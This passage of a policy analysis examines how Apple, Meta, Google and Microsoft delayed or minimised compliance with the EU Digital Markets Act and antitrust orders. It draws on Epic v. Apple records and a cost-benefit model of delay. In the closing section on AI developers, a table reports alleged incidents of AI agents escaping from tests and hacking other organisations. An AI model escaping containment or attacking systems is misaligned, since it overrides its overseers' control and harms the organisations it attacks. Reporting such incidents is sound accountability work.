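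Each of Meta's revisions followed a step by the Commission: the free option came after the preliminary findings, the limited changes after the order, and the clearer choice after the warning about penalties. A company that gives up only as much as it must would behave this way, but so might one that was unsure what the law required and adjusted as the regulator's view became clearer. Uncertainty is a more convincing explanation for the first revision than for the later ones, which Meta made after a formal decision against it.

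### Google's two cases

Google's fine covered breaches of two duties. The Commission imposed €460 million because Google displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominently than those of competitors. It imposed the other €430 million because the fees and conditions of Google's app store, Google Play, kept developers from freely directing users to cheaper offers elsewhere, according to Stanciuc's *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (2026). Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that Google had 60 days to end both practices or risk periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

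Google loosened its app store terms 23 days before the fine. From 30 June 2026, developers could use their own billing systems and websites to sell apps and subscriptions, according to Telecompaper's *Google confirms new Play Store terms to roll out from end-June*. The timing is weak evidence of deadline gaming in the EU, because Google introduced the terms in the United States and the United Kingdom on the same date and was responding to competition cases there as well.

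Rao (2026) reports in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine* that the Commission acknowledged some of Google's steps but fined it anyway. Google replied that it had tried to comply by removing features such as direct travel booking links from its search results, and that bookings and tourism revenue had then fallen. It also objected that the Commission's demands on Google Play would let developers bypass its app review and expose users to more risk.

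Google has an interest in making compliance look harmful, but its argument about search is more substantial than Apple's defence of its link limits. Comparison websites want the same prominence as Google's own services, while hotels may prefer that users book with them directly. A company can fail to balance these interests without aiming for the least compliance it can defend. The dispute over Google Play is closer to Apple's, because both app stores collect a fee on sales that the law is meant to let developers make elsewhere.

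### Apple's browser choice screen

The Commission's other investigation into Apple ended without a fine. The DMA requires Apple to let iPhone users remove preinstalled apps, change default settings easily and choose a browser from a list. In March 2024 Apple introduced a choice screen that appeared when a user first opened Safari, its own browser. The Commission suspected that the design discouraged people from making a real choice.

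Apple redesigned its browser choice screen while the investigation was running. It added information about each browser and showed the new screen to people who still had Safari as their default, including those who had seen the old one. It also let users delete Safari and several other preinstalled apps, and it put the default settings in a single menu. The Commission closed the case in April 2025 without finding a breach. The investigation took as long as the steering case, but users received most of the changes months before it ended, and Apple had no fine to appeal.

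Apple's revision of its choice screen is the best example of regulatory dialogue working under the DMA. But the first screen was narrower than the one Apple later proved able to build, so the case does not show that Apple complied willingly from the start. Van den Boom and Podszun want a formal finding of breach when compliance is delayed in this way.

Money probably explains much of the difference between the two Apple cases. Apple risks losing a commission of up to 30% on every purchase that moves to a developer's website. It also loses money when a user switches browsers, because Google pays Apple for searches made in Safari, but that loss is smaller and less direct. The browser duty was also easier to meet because the Commission and Apple could discuss the design of a screen without having to agree on a price.

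### Compliance in stages and thin reports

Like Apple and Meta, other gatekeepers made their changes in stages. Feasey and colleagues interviewed people involved with the DMA and found that they had stopped expecting full compliance by March 2024. Gatekeepers had taken some steps before the deadline and others at various times afterwards. Some of this was unavoidable, because the changes were complex and the products kept developing. But making changes one at a time can weaken a remedy. For example, users who see successive versions of a choice screen may tire of it and stop paying attention.

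Feasey and colleagues blame part of this on the Commission's reluctance to give guidance, which gave gatekeepers a reason to try a compliance measure, wait for the Commission's reaction and then adjust. The Commission had reason to be cautious, since a gatekeeper could use early guidance against it in later litigation. More predictable enforcement would not fully solve the problem, because companies that can always foresee the regulator's response can work out the minimum that avoids a fine and delay the rest.

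The yearly compliance reports did little to expose these delays. Some interviewees said that most of the public reports of March 2024 did not meet the requirements of the Commission's template, and that nothing happened as a result. Feasey and colleagues think the Commission may be unable to base a non-compliance decision on a poor report alone. A report also goes out of date as soon as the gatekeeper changes its product, and the DMA does not require gatekeepers to tell business users about changes in advance, which makes it difficult for rivals to prepare services that depend on those changes.

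Most of the business users that the law is meant to help did not know who the gatekeepers' compliance officers were. About half of those interviewed found the Commission's public workshops useful for making gatekeepers explain themselves, but nobody suggested that the workshops had greatly changed what gatekeepers did. Some business users feared retaliation if they complained, so the complaints that reach the Commission may understate the problem.

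The interviews took place before the first fines and the second round of reports, so they cover the DMA's earliest phase. All three researchers belong to CERRE, a think tank that receives money from gatekeepers, business users and regulators. The funding does not seem to have made them lenient, since they criticise both the gatekeepers and the Commission.

### Two assessments from 2026

The European Commission's first formal assessment of the DMA, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026), concluded that the law "remains fit for purpose" and did not need revision. Makers of alternative browsers had reported a surge in use because of choice screens, and more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, had adopted new tools for moving data between services. New app stores had opened, and other messaging services could now connect with WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger.

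In its review of the Act, the European Commission also acknowledged that some gatekeepers had taken approaches that "may delay or limit effective implementation". This was a mild way to describe companies it had already fined. By then it had opened seven non-compliance investigations, four of which were still running. The Commission enforces the Act itself, so it had some reason to emphasise progress, and many of the benefits it listed came from companies' own reports.

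BEUC, the umbrella organisation for Europe's consumer groups, gave a harsher assessment in November. Its *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) argues that six of the seven gatekeepers, all except Booking, "still likely breach the DMA far too often". It says most of them frequently use biased screen designs to dissuade people from choosing alternatives. It also accuses several of stalling on the duties that affect the core of their business, such as those on consent at Meta, steering at Apple, the ranking of Google's own services in search results and price controls at Amazon.

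BEUC is an advocacy group, and its report summarises evidence of potential breaches it sent to the Commission between June 2025 and June 2026. Regulators had not confirmed all of these breaches. The period ended before Google's fine and Apple's latest terms, but it included about five months of Meta's new consent choice.

The two assessments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Most of the Commission's examples of progress concern browsers, data transfers and messaging, where a gatekeeper can usually comply without giving up its main source of income. BEUC's examples of stalling concern app store commissions, advertising data and control over rankings, where compliance costs much more. Apple likewise moved much further on browsers than on fees. Legal uncertainty alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the investigations into both began on the same day under the same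 new law.

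## What happened when authorities and courts ordered antitrust remedies?

Antitrust orders against Apple, Google and Microsoft each had problems that lasted more than a year, even though such an order should leave a company less room for doubt than the DMA did in 2024, because it applies to one company and follows an investigation of that company's conduct. Apple's case is the most informative, because a judge obtained internal documents in which its executives compared ways of complying. No comparable documents have emerged from Google or Microsoft, so their motives can only be inferred.

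### Epic v. Apple

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. In September 2021 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal district judge in northern California, rejected Epic's antitrust claims but ruled that Apple's anti-steering rules broke California's unfair competition law. Her one-page injunction barred Apple from prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that direct an app's users to other ways of paying.

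Apple appealed, and an appeals court suspended the injunction that December. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 16 January 2024, and Apple introduced its new terms within hours. The injunction took effect the next day, 28 months after the judgment.

Developers could now link to their own websites, but Apple would take 27% of whatever a user bought there within seven days of following the link. This was three percentage points below its usual rate, but the developer had to cover the cost of payment processing. If processing a $10 purchase cost 50 cents, the developer would keep $6.80 from a sale through a link and $7 from a sale through Apple.

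Apple also made the links hard to use. It added a warning screen and barred the links from carrying user data, and it brought similar versions of both restrictions to the EU two months later. A link could not look like a visible button, had to follow one of five templates, and could not appear on the pages where users normally bought things.

Apple had published these terms and described them to the court as compliance. Epic challenged them in March 2024. At hearings that May, Apple produced no evidence that any large developer was willing to accept them. The judge came to suspect that Apple had prepared its explanations for the courtroom, and she ordered it to hand over every document about how it had decided on the terms.

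Producing the documents took months. By the end of September Apple had produced about 89,000, but it claimed attorney-client privilege over more than a third of the relevant ones. A second judge examined eleven samples and found most of the claims unsubstantiated. Apple then reviewed its claims again and dropped about 42% of them. Outside reviewers upheld most of the remaining claims, but Gonzalez Rogers still concluded that Apple had used delaying tactics and that "delay equaled profits".

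### How Apple chose its terms

The court rulings reproduced in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026) describe almost meeting by meeting how Apple decided to respond to the injunction. In May 2023, a month after the appeals court upheld the injunction, Apple's staff compared two proposals and estimated what each would cost the company. Apple eventually combined the more restrictive parts of both.

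| Option | Commission on linked purchases | Limits on links | Expected loss of revenue for Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | None | Limits on placement and appearance | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars |
| Proposal 2 | 27% | Few | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Terms of January 2024 | 27% | Limits on placement, appearance and wording, plus a warning screen | Little or nothing, according to the judge |

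Apple knew that hardly anyone would use the links. Its staff wrote that a three-point discount would lead to "very little developer adoption", and the dating app company Bumble had told Apple that payment costs were well above the discount. Staff also noted that Apple expected complaints because of its similar approach in the Netherlands. They calculated how many customers would give up before reaching a developer's website, and when these lost sales would cost the developer more than it saved in commission. Employees working on the warning screen discussed how to make it "scarier".

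One set of notes records the team's plan to devise several models within the range of "what we think the judge will accept" and to "start with the minimum", which is close to a definition of minimal compliance.

Phil Schiller, a senior Apple executive who had sat through the whole trial, opposed the commission and questioned whether the injunction allowed it. The chief financial officer, Luca Maestri, wanted it, and the chief executive, Tim Cook, decided in Maestri's favour on 5 July 2023. Staff had also considered lower rates, but one employee argued in an email that June that a lower rate would be no easier to justify than 27% and "just makes us less money".

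Apple therefore chose its commission six months before it told developers. It had no duty to open the App Store while the injunction was suspended, so the wait alone was lawful. But Alex Roman, a vice-president of finance, later testified that Apple had decided on the rate only on 16 January 2024, which the judge called a lie under oath. Other employees testified that Apple had based the commission on a study by Analysis Group, a consulting firm. That study is dated January 2024, and the judge called Apple's reliance on it "a sham".

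According to the documents, an Apple manager also acknowledged the company's concern that waiving the commission in the United States would make it harder to justify one elsewhere. This gives some reason to doubt that Apple's European fees simply reflected its best reading of a new law. But the documents are about the American injunction and do not prove what Apple intended under the DMA.

### The contempt ruling and the appeals

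On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt for wilfully violating the injunction. She banned all commissions on linked purchases and nearly all the limits on links, with immediate effect, and referred Apple and Roman to federal prosecutors for a possible criminal case. "This is an injunction, not a negotiation," she wrote. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Apple violated U.S. court order, ending Apple’s 27% “commission” on external purchases* explains what the ruling meant for developers. Within days, Apple changed its American rules, replacing terms that had lasted for more than 15 months. In the EU, by contrast, Apple used the full 60 days that the Commission allowed.

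Apple argued that the judge had not mentioned commissions in the injunction and had accepted in 2021 that Apple could charge developers for its technology. It said that the limits on links protected users' privacy and security, and that choosing the most profitable way to comply was not bad faith. One executive had testified that the effective commission would be closer to 18%, because many purchases would happen after the seven days. The judge found no evidence that Apple had relied on this estimate when it set the rate.

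Three appeals judges unanimously upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. They reasoned that to "prohibit" something can also mean to hinder it severely, and that no rational developer would offer links at Apple's price. They also accepted the finding that Apple's privacy and security justifications were a pretext. Apple already let developers use links that carried user data for other purposes, and it required no warning when an app sold physical goods.

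Apple won an important point about the fee on appeal. The judges held that a permanent ban on all commissions was a punishment, because Apple could not end it by behaving better. They recommended that Gonzalez Rogers approve a fee covering the necessary costs of the links and some payment for the technology they use, and that Apple charge nothing until then. Apple was therefore right that the injunction left room for some commission, but this does not excuse one that it expected almost nobody to pay. That forecast and the false testimony together are much stronger evidence of intent than anything made public in the European cases.

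The contempt ruling against Apple is not yet final. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*) and limited its review to one legal question (iClarified, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*). Apple argues that a court should not punish it for violating the "spirit" of an injunction (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). In late November, 32 states and the District of Columbia urged the Court to uphold the ruling, as did Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

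Apple's argument deserves some weight, because American procedural rules require an injunction to state its terms specifically, and a company facing contempt should be able to tell from the order what it must not do. But no judge can list every evasion in advance. The appeals judges cited a 1949 Supreme Court decision, in which the Court reasoned that if an order covered only the schemes it named, a company could invent a new one each time the court added to the list. Even if Apple wins, it might not be cleared completely, because the appeals judges found that the ban on visible buttons and the five compulsory templates broke the literal terms of the injunction, regardless of its spirit.

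### Google Shopping

The Commission's 2017 order against Google was much looser than the American injunction. The Commission found that Google had favoured Google Shopping, its service for comparing products and prices across retailers, over rival comparison services in search results. It fined the company €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to stop. The European Commission (2017) explained that placement in search results matters a great deal to these services because visitors bring in revenue and attract more retailers.

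The Commission required equal treatment but let Google decide how to provide it. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, called compliance Google's "sole responsibility". *Google and Compliance with the Google Shopping Decision*, by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, calls the order surprisingly loose. It says Google had offered commitments three times during the seven-year investigation, and that the investigation and the rejected offers had given the Commission plenty of material for a detailed remedy.

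Google announced its solution in late September 2017, as the 90 days ran out. Rival services could now bid at auction for advertising slots in the box of product offers on its results page, which had previously shown only offers from Google Shopping. Hausfeld's *Antitrust remedies in digital markets* describes how Google also split its shopping business into two units, one of which would bid against the rivals. A Google spokesperson quoted by Lengow, which sells software to online retailers, promised that Google Shopping would compete "as if it were a separate business".

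Rivals objected that the auction could not be equal because Google both ran it and owned one of the bidders. Suppose a click is worth 50 cents to a comparison service and the winning bid is 45 cents. A rival that wins pays Google 45 cents and keeps five. If Google Shopping wins, it also pays 45 cents, but the money stays within Google. In an open letter quoted by PYMNTS, rivals called Google's bids "meaningless internal accounting". Separating the two units may have made Google Shopping bid more carefully, but Google still collected most of the value of a click whoever won.

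Most of the evidence suggests that the remedy failed to bring rivals more traffic, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence against Apple. Firstpost reported that about a dozen of an estimated 200 to 300 European comparison services had supplied product data to Google at the launch. More may have joined later, and a service can win slots without attracting many visitors to its own site. In November 2018, 14 services wrote to Vestager asking her to reject the auction. A year later she said that it was not working, according to Search Engine Land's *European antitrust chief says Google's auction-based shopping remedy not working* (2019). Her view carries more weight than the rivals' complaints because she had no revenue at stake, although she was judging the result of her own order.

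The most detailed study, Hausfeld's *Google's (Non-) Compliance*, uses traffic and revenue data from 25 comparison services in 21 European markets to argue that Google had not complied. Hausfeld is a law firm that acts for companies in disputes with Google, and the services that supplied the data stood to gain from a tougher remedy. Before the auction began, Google had argued in *The European Commission decision on online shopping* that some comparison services had naturally become less popular because Amazon had become the first place people searched for products. If this is right, even a fair remedy might have brought them little traffic.

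The Commission monitored the auction but never formally decided whether the auction complied with the 2017 order. Google kept the auction while it fought the original decision in court, and it lost its final appeal in September 2024. By then the Commission was already investigating Google's search results under the DMA. That investigation led to part of Google's fine in July 2026, almost nine years after the auction began. The Commission imposed the fine under a different law from the 2017 order, so the fine does not prove that the auction broke that order.

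There is also no proof that Google designed the auction to fail. It had a motive, because Deutsche Bank analysts cited by Firstpost estimated that product advertisements in Europe would bring in $4 billion to $5 billion in 2017. But Google already sold most of its advertising by auction, so it might have chosen this one in good faith. The order was so general that Google could defend the auction as equal treatment, and proving otherwise would have required a new investigation.

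### Microsoft's browser choice screen

Microsoft's obligation was more specific. In December 2009, it settled an EU investigation into its bundling of the Internet Explorer browser with Windows by promising to show European users a screen where they could choose another browser. The Commission made this promise legally binding until 2014. The screen appeared from March 2010 and led to 84 million browser downloads by that November, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013).

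From May 2011 to July 2012, Microsoft failed to show the screen to about 15 million people whose computers ran Service Pack 1, an update to Windows 7. Microsoft (2012) blamed a technical error. Windows Update used a set of rules to decide which computers should receive the screen, and the engineers responsible did not realise they had to revise those rules for Service Pack 1. The company estimated that the screen still reached about 90% of the computers that should have had it. In December 2011, Microsoft told the Commission that it believed the screen was reaching all of them.

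Neither Microsoft nor the Commission noticed the gap until someone else reported it. The Financial Times named Google and the browser maker Opera as the sources, but neither company would confirm this, according to Computerworld's *Who ratted out Microsoft on browser ballot absence?* (2013). Once the Commission passed on the reports, Microsoft developed a fix in one business day and began distributing it on 3 July 2012. It apologised, hired outside lawyers to investigate and offered to show the screen 15 months longer than it had promised.

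In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, its first fine for breaking a binding commitment of this kind. Jones Day calculated in its *Antitrust Alert* that the fine was 1.02% of the company's yearly turnover. The legal maximum was 10%. The Commission reduced the fine because Microsoft had cooperated. Microsoft (2013) took "full responsibility", and it decided not to appeal, according to Engadget's *Microsoft hit with $730 million fine in Europe over browser choice 'non-compliance'* (2013).

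Some critics did not believe the failure was an accident. Robert Lande, a law professor quoted by Computerworld, could accept a technical glitch that lasted a month, but not one that lasted 15. Microsoft also seems to have benefited. Internet Explorer's share of European browser use fell by 0.5 percentage points a month while the screen was missing, compared with 0.64 before and 0.58 afterwards. Firefox's share fell by 0.47 points a month, more than twice its earlier rate, and its maker, Mozilla, estimated that it had missed 8.8 million downloads. Computerworld cautions that these changes may have had other causes, since both browsers had been losing users to Google's Chrome for years.

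Microsoft benefited from the fault, but the known facts fit carelessness better than a plan. The screen continued to appear on most computers, and Microsoft restored it within days of hearing about the fault. Microsoft had also already paid daily penalties in an earlier EU case, so leaving the screen out deliberately would have been a large risk for a small gain in browser use. Apple, by contrast, defended its terms for more than a year after Epic challenged them and changed them only when a judge ordered it to.

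The length of the failure had more to do with how the Commission checked compliance. Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner at the time, said he had "trusted the company's reports were accurate", according to ITPro's *EU to revisit Microsoft browser case*. The screen had already been missing for seven months when Microsoft filed its report in December 2011. The Commission could have found the fault by setting up a new computer, but it did not learn of it for another seven months.

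## Why does it pay to delay and do the minimum?

Before Apple opened its American App Store to outside links, its staff estimated what each way of complying would cost. Any company facing an expensive new duty can make a similar estimate, and it will often find that delay is more profitable. The company keeps earning money from the old practice while it waits, and a fine comes later, if at all.

### A simple model

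The incentive to delay depends on four quantities:

- *g* is the extra income the company earns for each day it does not fully comply.
- *T* is the number of days the delay lasts.
- *p* is the chance that an authority fines the company, from 0 to 1.
- *F* is the size of the fine.

Delay pays when the total gain from waiting (*g* × *T*) is greater than the fine the company should expect on average (*p* × *F*). The daily gain, *g*, includes only income the company would lose by complying fully. If an app store earns €5 million a day and would still earn €4 million after complying, *g* is €1 million.

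Apple's duty to allow links in Europe began on 7 March 2024. The Commission fined the company €500 million on 23 April 2025, 412 days later, and gave it another 60 days to comply, so *T* is 472 days. If Apple had been certain of this fine, delay would have been profitable if it gained the company more than about €1.06 million a day.

The delay may have lasted much longer. Apple's October 2026 terms, which it announced had resolved its disagreements with the Commission, took effect 938 days after the duty began.

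| Length of delay | Break-even daily gain if the fine is certain (*p* = 1) | Break-even daily gain at even odds (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 472 days, to the end of the Commission's 60 days | €1.06 million | €0.53 million |
| 938 days, to the start of the October 2026 terms | €0.53 million | €0.27 million |

The second row probably overstates the benefit of delay, because Apple lifted most of its limits on links in June 2025 and its daily gain likely fell then.

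Apple has not published how much it gained by delaying, but the gain could not exceed its total commissions in the EU. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that Apple earned $27.39 billion in App Store commissions worldwide in 2024, according to MacTech's *Apple's U.S. App Store garnered over US$10 last year* (2025). Luca Maestri, then Apple's chief financial officer, put the EU's share of App Store revenue at roughly 7%, as 9to5Mac reported. These figures imply EU commissions of about $5.2 million (€4.8 million) a day. Over a delay of 472 days, waiting paid only if full compliance would have cost Apple more than about 22% of that income if a fine was certain, or 11% if the chance of a fine was 50%.

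Whether compliance would have cost Apple that much depends on what counts as compliance. If Apple could not charge a commission on linked purchases, 22% of spending would have to move to links for it to lose that amount. Under the October 2026 terms, Apple earns 26% on a standard in-app purchase and 15% on a linked one, so it loses only about two-fifths of its commission when a purchase moves. About half of all spending would then have to move to produce the same loss.

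Apple's staff had expected links without a commission to cost the company between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars in the United States. A 22% loss there would be about $2.2 billion a year, which is within that range but well above its lower end. The European fine may therefore have been close to, or even more than, what Apple gained. The fine was only 0.14% of Apple's worldwide turnover, but turnover is a poor guide to whether a fine deters a particular breach.

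Apple also had to choose its terms before it knew *p* or *F*. The legal maximum was 10% of turnover, or about €36 billion. Even a 5% chance of a fine that size would have made delay unprofitable unless compliance cost Apple about four-fifths of its EU commissions. But the maximum was unlikely for a first offence under a new law. The DMA requires the European Commission to consider the gravity, duration and recurrence of a breach, and Apple had no earlier breach. The Commission also reasoned that it had no duty to investigate the effects of the breach when judging its gravity. The fine therefore did not rise with Apple's gain, and under such a rule the companies with the most lucrative practices have the most reason to wait.

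The same model explains minimal compliance. Suppose a practice earns €1 million a day, the delay lasts 500 days and the fine would be €600 million. A company that openly refuses to comply gains €500 million, but if its chance of being fined is 95%, its expected fine is €570 million. If it instead makes a small change that costs a fifth of the gain but gives its lawyers an arguable case, the chance of a fine might fall to 50%. It then gains €400 million against an expected fine of €300 million.

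### What the model leaves out

Legal costs make delay more expensive, but they are probably small beside the income of a large app store. In the Epic case, for example, the judge ordered Apple to pay for the outside review of its privilege claims and for Epic's legal fees on that issue. Private damages could matter more, because Apple has to hand back part of its gain if developers can recover commissions it should not have charged.

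The later a company pays a fine, the less the fine costs, because the company can earn interest on the money in the meantime. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a €500 million fine due in six years is equivalent to €373 million now. The saving is small under the DMA, where a company must pay or guarantee the fine within months, but large for an Irish GDPR fine that is in court for years.

Concern for reputation could make delay more or less worthwhile. A company that stalls may face stricter regulators and harsher laws later, but one that complies readily may find other governments asking for the same. In 2025 an Australian judge ruled against Apple and Google in cases brought by Epic. *Selective Confusion*, a study by Picht, Nenadic and colleagues of how gatekeepers apply the DMA outside the EU, reports that he agreed with Epic that Apple's changes in Europe showed what a market looks like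 without Apple's anti-competitive conduct. Part of the gain from holding out in Europe may therefore come from other countries, which would put the true *g* above any figure based on European sales alone.

### What lengthens delay or makes a fine less likely

Vague duties lengthen *T* because the authority must establish what the law requires before it can prove a breach. *The Metrics of the DMA's Success*, from ICLE, an American research centre critical of the law, points out that the DMA aims for fair and contestable markets but does not define when a market is either. The Commission asked gatekeepers to explain in their compliance reports how each measure served these aims. The gatekeepers avoided a definite answer, which ICLE considers logical because the Commission could later have held them to any indicator they named. If so, companies benefit from some of the vagueness they complain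 about.

Even a formal decision can leave a duty imprecise. The Commission ordered Apple to keep any fee for acquiring a customer "commensurate to the value of the initial acquisition", but set no figure. Apple could therefore restructure its fees in June 2025 and again in 2026 without exceeding any stated limit, and each new structure needed a new assessment.

A company also benefits from knowing more than the regulator. Only the company knows which alternatives it considered and how much income each would cost, so the authority has to ask. The Commission sent Apple five requests for information between March and September 2024, and Apple answered the first in four instalments over two months. Outsiders had even less information. Picht and colleagues note that Apple's first compliance report was 12 pages long and the later version 240, so anyone checking the first had little detail to test.

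Feasey and colleagues describe one way for the Commission to narrow this gap. The Commission assigned some staff to follow a single duty across several gatekeepers, so they could compare what each had managed to do. One gatekeeper confirmed that the Commission had compared it with others, though most of the business users interviewed for the study had seen no sign of this. The method works best when several companies offer similar products, and it cannot show how much a company earns from waiting.

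A company can time its concessions when it can predict the regulator's next step. If it expects the Commission to close a DMA case once it complies, it can keep the old practice until shortly before the decision and still avoid a fine, so *p* stays close to zero for most of the delay. The case over Apple's browser choice screen followed this pattern, although that does not prove Apple planned it.

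Feasey and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some unpredictability about when the Commission will escalate, although gatekeepers asked for clearer signals. They also want the Commission to give more guidance on what the law requires. This is compatible with unpredictable timing because such guidance removes a reason for delay without revealing how long a company can wait before enforcement starts.

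Unpredictable enforcement can add to some gatekeepers' existing worry that the Commission, a political body, targets them unfairly. Predictability can also help, because a company that knows it will be fined more than it gains by delaying has a strong reason to comply on time. It becomes a problem when the company can predict that nothing will happen for a year.

### Explanations other than profit

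Apple gives a different account of its European case. In a statement quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple's App Store still in violation of DMA, 30 days to comply*, the company said the Commission had "continuously moved the goalposts on compliance" and repeatedly blocked Apple's efforts to introduce a new solution. It also said the Commission's actions threatened users' privacy and security. Companies usually explain late or narrow compliance by citing some mix of unclear rules, refused guidance, difficult engineering and security.

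Unclear rules are a problem in parts of the DMA. ICLE points out that the law leaves many duties open to further specification, so it is hard to claim that gatekeepers always knew which technical changes to make. This argument helps Apple less in the dispute over links, because the law treats that duty as clear enough to apply directly.

The complaint about guidance also has some basis. Feasey and colleagues note that Japan's competition authority published guidelines on a similar law for smartphones before companies had to comply, which the Commission refused to do. In its decision against Apple, the Commission argued that it had to give written guidance only in its preliminary findings, which it issued on 24 June 2024. Apple therefore spent the first 109 days without a written view, although it discussed its terms with officials at four meetings in that time. Missing guidance is a much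 weaker explanation for the remaining 363 days. Apple also did not need the Commission's approval to lift its limits on links, so it is hard to see how officials could have blocked that part of the change.

Some duties take a long time to carry out. In March 2025 the Commission told Apple how to open iPhone notifications to other companies' devices and gave it until June 2026 to finish, though the Commission added that Apple could and should have started earlier. By contrast, the Commission found that allowing links required no complex technical measures, and Apple had already written fuller terms in August 2024.

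Security concerns can be sincere even when they suit the company. The DMA requires Meta to let other messaging services connect with WhatsApp, but two rivals, Threema and Signal, do not want to connect. Picht and colleagues report that both cite the security and privacy of their own users. Neither has an interest in protecting WhatsApp's position, so their refusal makes security a credible reason for caution in messaging, though not for caution about a link to a developer's website.

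### How to tell the explanations apart

Three kinds of evidence help separate profitable delay from the other explanations: the timing of the change, the places where the company offers it, and documents written at the time.

| Explanation | Likely content of internal documents | Likely timing of the change | Likely reach of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay is profitable | Estimates of lost income | When a penalty is close | Only where the law requires it |
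| The rules or guidance are unclear | Questions about what the rule means | Soon after the authority explains it | Limited until the meaning is settled |
| The engineering is difficult | Work plans and technical obstacles | When the work is finished | Wider, once the company has built it |
| The change is unsafe | Risk assessments from before the dispute | Gradual, with safeguards | Only where the law requires it |

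Internal documents are the strongest evidence because the people who wrote them were deciding what to do, not defending it. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, the appeals court's opinion in the American case, Judge Smith (2025) recounts Apple's revenue estimates, which fit the first row of the table. The same record undermines Apple's security argument. Apple executive Phil Schiller had claimed that showing outside links next to Apple's own payment option would expose users to more fraud, but the trial judge wrote that "no real-time business documents credit that view", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *U.S. Judge Rules Apple Is Not in Compliance With Injunction*.

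Such documents are rare, and other companies may respond to the Epic case by putting less in writing. Apple is also still contesting the contempt ruling. In its *Application for Stay of District Court Proceedings* (2026), it asked the Supreme Court to pause the lower-court case until the justices decided the contempt question.

The timing of a company's compliance is easy to observe but hard to interpret. If a company says a change is technically difficult and then makes it within days of an order, difficulty was probably not the real obstacle. But an order also settles what the law means, so the company may have been delaying for profit or may have been unsure what the law required. Comparing how the company responded to an explanation with how it responded to a penalty is more useful. Microsoft developed a fix for its missing browser choice screen within one business day of the Commission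 pointing out the fault, long before any fine. Apple had the Commission's written reasons on links in June 2024 but changed its European terms a year later, when daily penalties were about to become possible.

Picht and colleagues studied where gatekeepers offer the changes they make for the DMA. The DMA applies only to users in the EU and, in practice, the wider European Economic Area (EEA), so a gatekeeper that offers the same change elsewhere does so voluntarily or because of another law. The researchers read the gatekeepers' compliance reports, contract terms, blog posts and help pages, partly with AI tools whose results they checked by hand. They focused particularly on Switzerland, which is outside both the EU and the EEA.

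No gatekeeper applied the whole DMA worldwide. Apple, Google and Booking mostly kept their changes within the EU or the EEA, while Microsoft, Meta and ByteDance generally included Switzerland. Gatekeepers rarely extended a measure that the Commission was investigating. For instance, Apple did not extend its European terms on links, and Google did not extend the changes it made to how it ranks its own services in search results. Meta was the main exception, as it applied almost all of its DMA measures in Switzerland, including pay-or-consent.

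Apple and Google applied their data measures more widely. Both extended worldwide the measures that give business users access to data and, with some limits, those that let people move their data to other services. Picht and colleagues offer several reasons. Many countries already have privacy laws similar to the GDPR, so extending these measures cost little extra. Privacy is also good advertising, and Google had largely met some of the duties before the DMA existed.

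The researchers conclude that gatekeepers probably consider how burdensome each duty is when deciding how widely to apply it, and they expect companies to do as little as possible on the most burdensome ones. Their evidence is indirect because they saw no internal documents. Some of the gatekeepers' statements also seemed so contradictory that the researchers may have misjudged individual measures. For example, Amazon described its measures as applying in the EU, but a shopper in Switzerland who visited its German store saw the same data choices.

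The link between investigations and limited reach may also have other explanations. The Commission tends to investigate the practices that earn the most money, which a company would want to keep elsewhere even without an investigation. A company may also reasonably wait to learn whether a measure is lawful before extending it. Limiting a change to Europe breaks no rule, so it doesn't by itself show that the company complied badly there.

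A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems. Microsoft lets Windows users everywhere remove its Camera and Photos apps, but only users in the EEA and Switzerland can remove its Edge browser and Bing search. Microsoft has already built a way to remove Edge, so offering it in Canada shouldn't be much harder or more dangerous than offering it in Switzerland. The obvious difference between these products is that Edge and Bing matter far more to Microsoft's business than a camera app does.

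## Do AI developers already behave this way?

Some AI developers have treated voluntary promises this way, but nobody has yet proved that they treat binding AI law the same way. By early December 2026, no regulator or court had announced a finding that a developer broke SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Both sets of rules are new, and the Commission has been able to fine developers only since August. Most of the record consists of undecided disputes and conduct that might be minimal compliance but also has an innocent explanation.

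The table grades each item as evidence of deadline gaming or minimal compliance. "Proven" means public facts settle the matter. "Alleged" means someone has accused a developer and no authority has decided whether the accusation is true. "Ambiguous" means the facts are fairly clear but allow an innocent explanation.

| Duty or promise | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's code of practice (2025) | Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed one chapter of three | Ambiguous |
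| The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce severe risks | AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations | Alleged |
| SB 53's duty to follow one's own safety framework | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards | Alleged |
| Notice of a breach of Australia's Medicare portal | The government learned of it about three months later | Ambiguous |
| AB 2013, California's law on training data | Four developers published vague disclosures | Ambiguous |
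| The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Some signatories published nothing in time, and xAI published only a draft | Proven |
| Promises to the White House (2023) | Companies published evidence for about half of what they had promised | Ambiguous |
| Promises to pause development near certain danger limits | Four developers reportedly weakened or dropped them | Ambiguous |

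### The code of practice

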